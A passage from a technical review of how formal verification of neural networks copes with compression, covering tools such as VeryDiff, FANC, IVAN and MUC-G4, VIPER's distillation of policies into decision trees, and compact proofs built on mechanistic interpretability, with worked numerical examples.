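For p = 0.9 this is about 2.2, so the rule allows a d of just under 1.1. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved 77 statements of this kind, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the problems both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically over 300 times faster.

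The guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the original model had less confidence, and compression changes those answers most easily. It can also be nearly vacuous. For three networks, the tools could prove agreement only where the original's confidence was at least 99.99999%.

### Reusing parts of the old proof

An auditor who needs to prove one property of the new network, rather than its closeness to the old one, can verify that property again using the earlier proof as a starting point. The verifier uses the new weights throughout, so a poor starting point slows verification but can't produce a false proof.

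#### Proof transfer

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that reuses results from a middle layer. FANC builds a template, which is a range for each neuron in that layer. The verifier proves once that any activations inside the template lead to the right label. For each later query, it computes the possible activations up to that layer and stops if they fit inside the template.

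This helps when many queries concern the same image. A 2-by-2 patch can be placed in 729 positions on a digit image, and each position is a separate query. After compression, FANC adjusts the templates and checks them against the new network's later layers, then uses them for all 729 queries.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the benefit. If the network has L layers, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of the queries fit inside a template, then

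speed-up = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ(L − k)/L)

The overhead is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of ordinary verification time. For a model with seven layers, a template at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.1, verification is 2.2 times as fast as without templates if 90% of queries fit the template, and slightly slower if only 10% do.

Whether queries can share a template depends on which neurons are unstable, meaning that they can be either active or inactive within a query's region. A template must allow for every neuron that is unstable in any query it covers. If each query has different unstable neurons, a template wide enough for all of them is usually too imprecise to prove anything. Das and colleagues' method places templates automatically and skips them where they are unlikely to help, which made it 1.13 times as fast as an existing template method. They studied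 repeated queries on one network, but FANC relies on the same kind of template.

#### Search trees and conflicts

IVAN, a tool that Ugare and colleagues introduced in 2023, saves the tree of cases from a branch-and-bound proof and reuses it to verify a changed version of the network. In their example, verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine bound calculations. Starting from the old tree's five final cases takes five, and removing a split that had helped little reduces this to three.

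Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, first search the cases in the old tree that seem most likely to contain a violation. In tests on 15 pruned or quantized networks, this method found violations faster than IVAN but was no faster when the property held. It therefore mainly helps an auditor when the changed network violates the property.

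*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) saves conflicts, which are small sets of neuron states that rule out a forbidden output. Before reusing a conflict, the verifier checks that it still holds in the changed network. If the conflict is "neuron 1 is inactive", the verifier can then skip every case in which neuron 1 is inactive. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also builds conflict reuse into branch and bound.

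| Tool and networks | Neurons | Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANC, image classifiers | 1,400–8,960 | 8- or 16-bit weights | Median 1.55, at most 4.1 |
| FANC, image classifiers | 1,400–8,960 | Pruning, 10–90% | Median 1.48, at most 2.8 |
| IVAN, image classifiers | 512–9,508 | 8- or 16-bit weights | Geometric mean 2.4 |
| IVAN, ACAS Xu | 300 | 8- or 16-bit weights | Geometric mean 3.8 |
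| MUC-G4, ACAS Xu | 300 | Quantization | Average 14.1 |
| MUC-G4, digit classifiers | 20–200 | Pruning, 20% of connections | Average 9.2 |

The baselines differ, so the table doesn't show which tool is fastest. Li and Li compared MUC-G4 with a plain solver they built themselves, and acknowledge that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. FANC's figures leave out the time spent creating templates. With that time included, verifying an original network and one quantized version with FANC was 0.99 to 2.35 times as fast as verifying both from scratch.

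The savings shrink as the changed network differs more from the original. FANC made verification of a fully connected digit classifier 2.8 times as fast with 60% of its weights pruned, 1.1 times as fast with 70%, and no faster with 80%. IVAN's speed-ups on image classifiers ranged from 1.9 to 4.4 times at 16 bits and from 1.3 to 2.0 times at 8 bits. After random changes of up to 10% to every weight, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of five networks. Neither tool was tested below 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits can change a weight by far more than 10%, as in the earlier example where 0.14 became 0.10, so these methods may help little at 4 bits.

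Pruning also invalidated more of MUC-G4's saved conflicts than quantization did. At least 95% of the conflicts still held in 94% of the quantized cases. After pruning, at least 80% held in only 47% of cases, and fewer than 20% held in 17% of cases.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

A developer can also make verification faster by changing the network first. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, found that making the weights sparser was alone enough to make some previously intractable problems tractable. Training the ReLUs to be stable, so that each stays in one state throughout the region, made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

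Stable neurons help because the verifier doesn't have to split them. If only 20 of a network's ReLUs are unstable, it has at most about a million activation patterns. Sparse weights make neurons more stable by narrowing their ranges. If a neuron takes 784 pixels as input with weights of size 0.05, and each pixel can change by 0.1, its weighted sum can move by 3.92. With a tenth of the connections, the sum can move by only about 0.39, so it is less likely to cross zero.

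Deleting weights after training shortens verification less reliably. In the FANC experiments, pruning 90% of the weights cut ordinary verification time from 81 to 49 seconds for a fully connected photograph classifier, but only from 32 to 27 seconds for a digit classifier. Verifying a convolutional network, in which the researchers pruned only the fully connected layers, took almost as long as before.

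Both changes can reduce accuracy. If no ReLU switches within a region, the whole network is linear there and can't fit a curved boundary between classes. The loss of accuracy depends on how large the region is and how strongly training enforces stability. Sparse training can instead require far more computation for the same ability, as it did for Gao and colleagues' transformers. The proof covers the modified network, so the developer has to deploy that one.

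### Replacing a policy with a decision tree

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani et al., 2018) introduced VIPER, which distils a neural network's policy into a decision tree. A decision tree chooses an action by checking a series of conditions, such as whether the speed is above 5.

VIPER trains the tree in rounds, which *MAVIPER* (2022) describes in detail:

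1. Let the current tree control the system and record the situations it reaches.
2. Label each one with the action the network would have chosen, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Resample the data so that situations in which a bad action would be costly appear more often.
4. Train a new tree on the result.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree. Letting the tree take control matters because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached. In step 3, the weight is the value of acting as the network does minus the value of the worst action. If these values are 10 and −90, the weight is 100, but if they are 10 and 9, it is 1.

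A decision tree is easy to check because each path through it is a short list of comparisons and ends in a single action. A verifier can examine the paths one by one to prove that a controller never turns left when an aircraft is close on that side. Proving that it never crashes also requires a model of how the system responds to the controller's actions.

How much performance is lost depends on the tree. According to a lemma in the VIPER paper, the total loss over T steps equals T times the average loss per step, measured in the situations the tree itself reaches. An average loss of 0.05 points over 200 steps therefore adds up to 10 points. A larger tree can copy the network more closely, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't follow the deep trees VIPER often grows. VIPER's trees are smaller than those of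 an earlier method, DAgger, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. VIPER also works only if the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions.

A proof about the tree covers the original network only if the two always choose the same action in the relevant region. To establish this, a verifier would have to show, for each path through the tree, that the network chooses the path's action for every input that follows that path. This requires verifying the network, which the tree was meant to avoid, so the practical choice is to deploy the tree instead.

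### Proofs based on a known circuit

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) demonstrated this on one-layer transformers with attention but no MLPs, whose task was to output the largest of K numbers. The proofs gave a lower bound on the models' accuracy.

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. If each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs to run. Suppose an analyst finds that the model attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can then check how much more strongly the model attends to each number than to each smaller one, and how well it copies each number. There are only 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers. The proof combines the worst results of these checks into a bound that covers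 all 17 million inputs.

A shorter proof can give a weaker bound, because it combines worst-case results that may never occur together. An incorrect explanation weakens the bound further, so the bound's tightness also tests the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is, and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

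The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was error without structure, the part of the weights that the explanation doesn't account for. A proof has to allow for such errors adding up in the worst possible way. A thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically sum to about 0.3, but a proof based only on their size must allow for a total of 10. With several such sources of error, the bound can become useless.

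Compression could therefore make a compact proof longer or weaker even if the model still gives the right answers. Rounding adds small errors to almost every weight, and an explanation of the circuit doesn't predict their signs. Pruning may remove part of the circuit, just as it can weaken the features in a sparse autoencoder, and a distilled student may need a new explanation. An exact rotation of the residual stream should not harm the proof if the auditor knows the rotation, since the proof can undo it. These are inferences from how the method works. No published study seems to compare compact proofs before and after compression, and Gross and colleagues left larger models, MLPs and layer normalization to future work.
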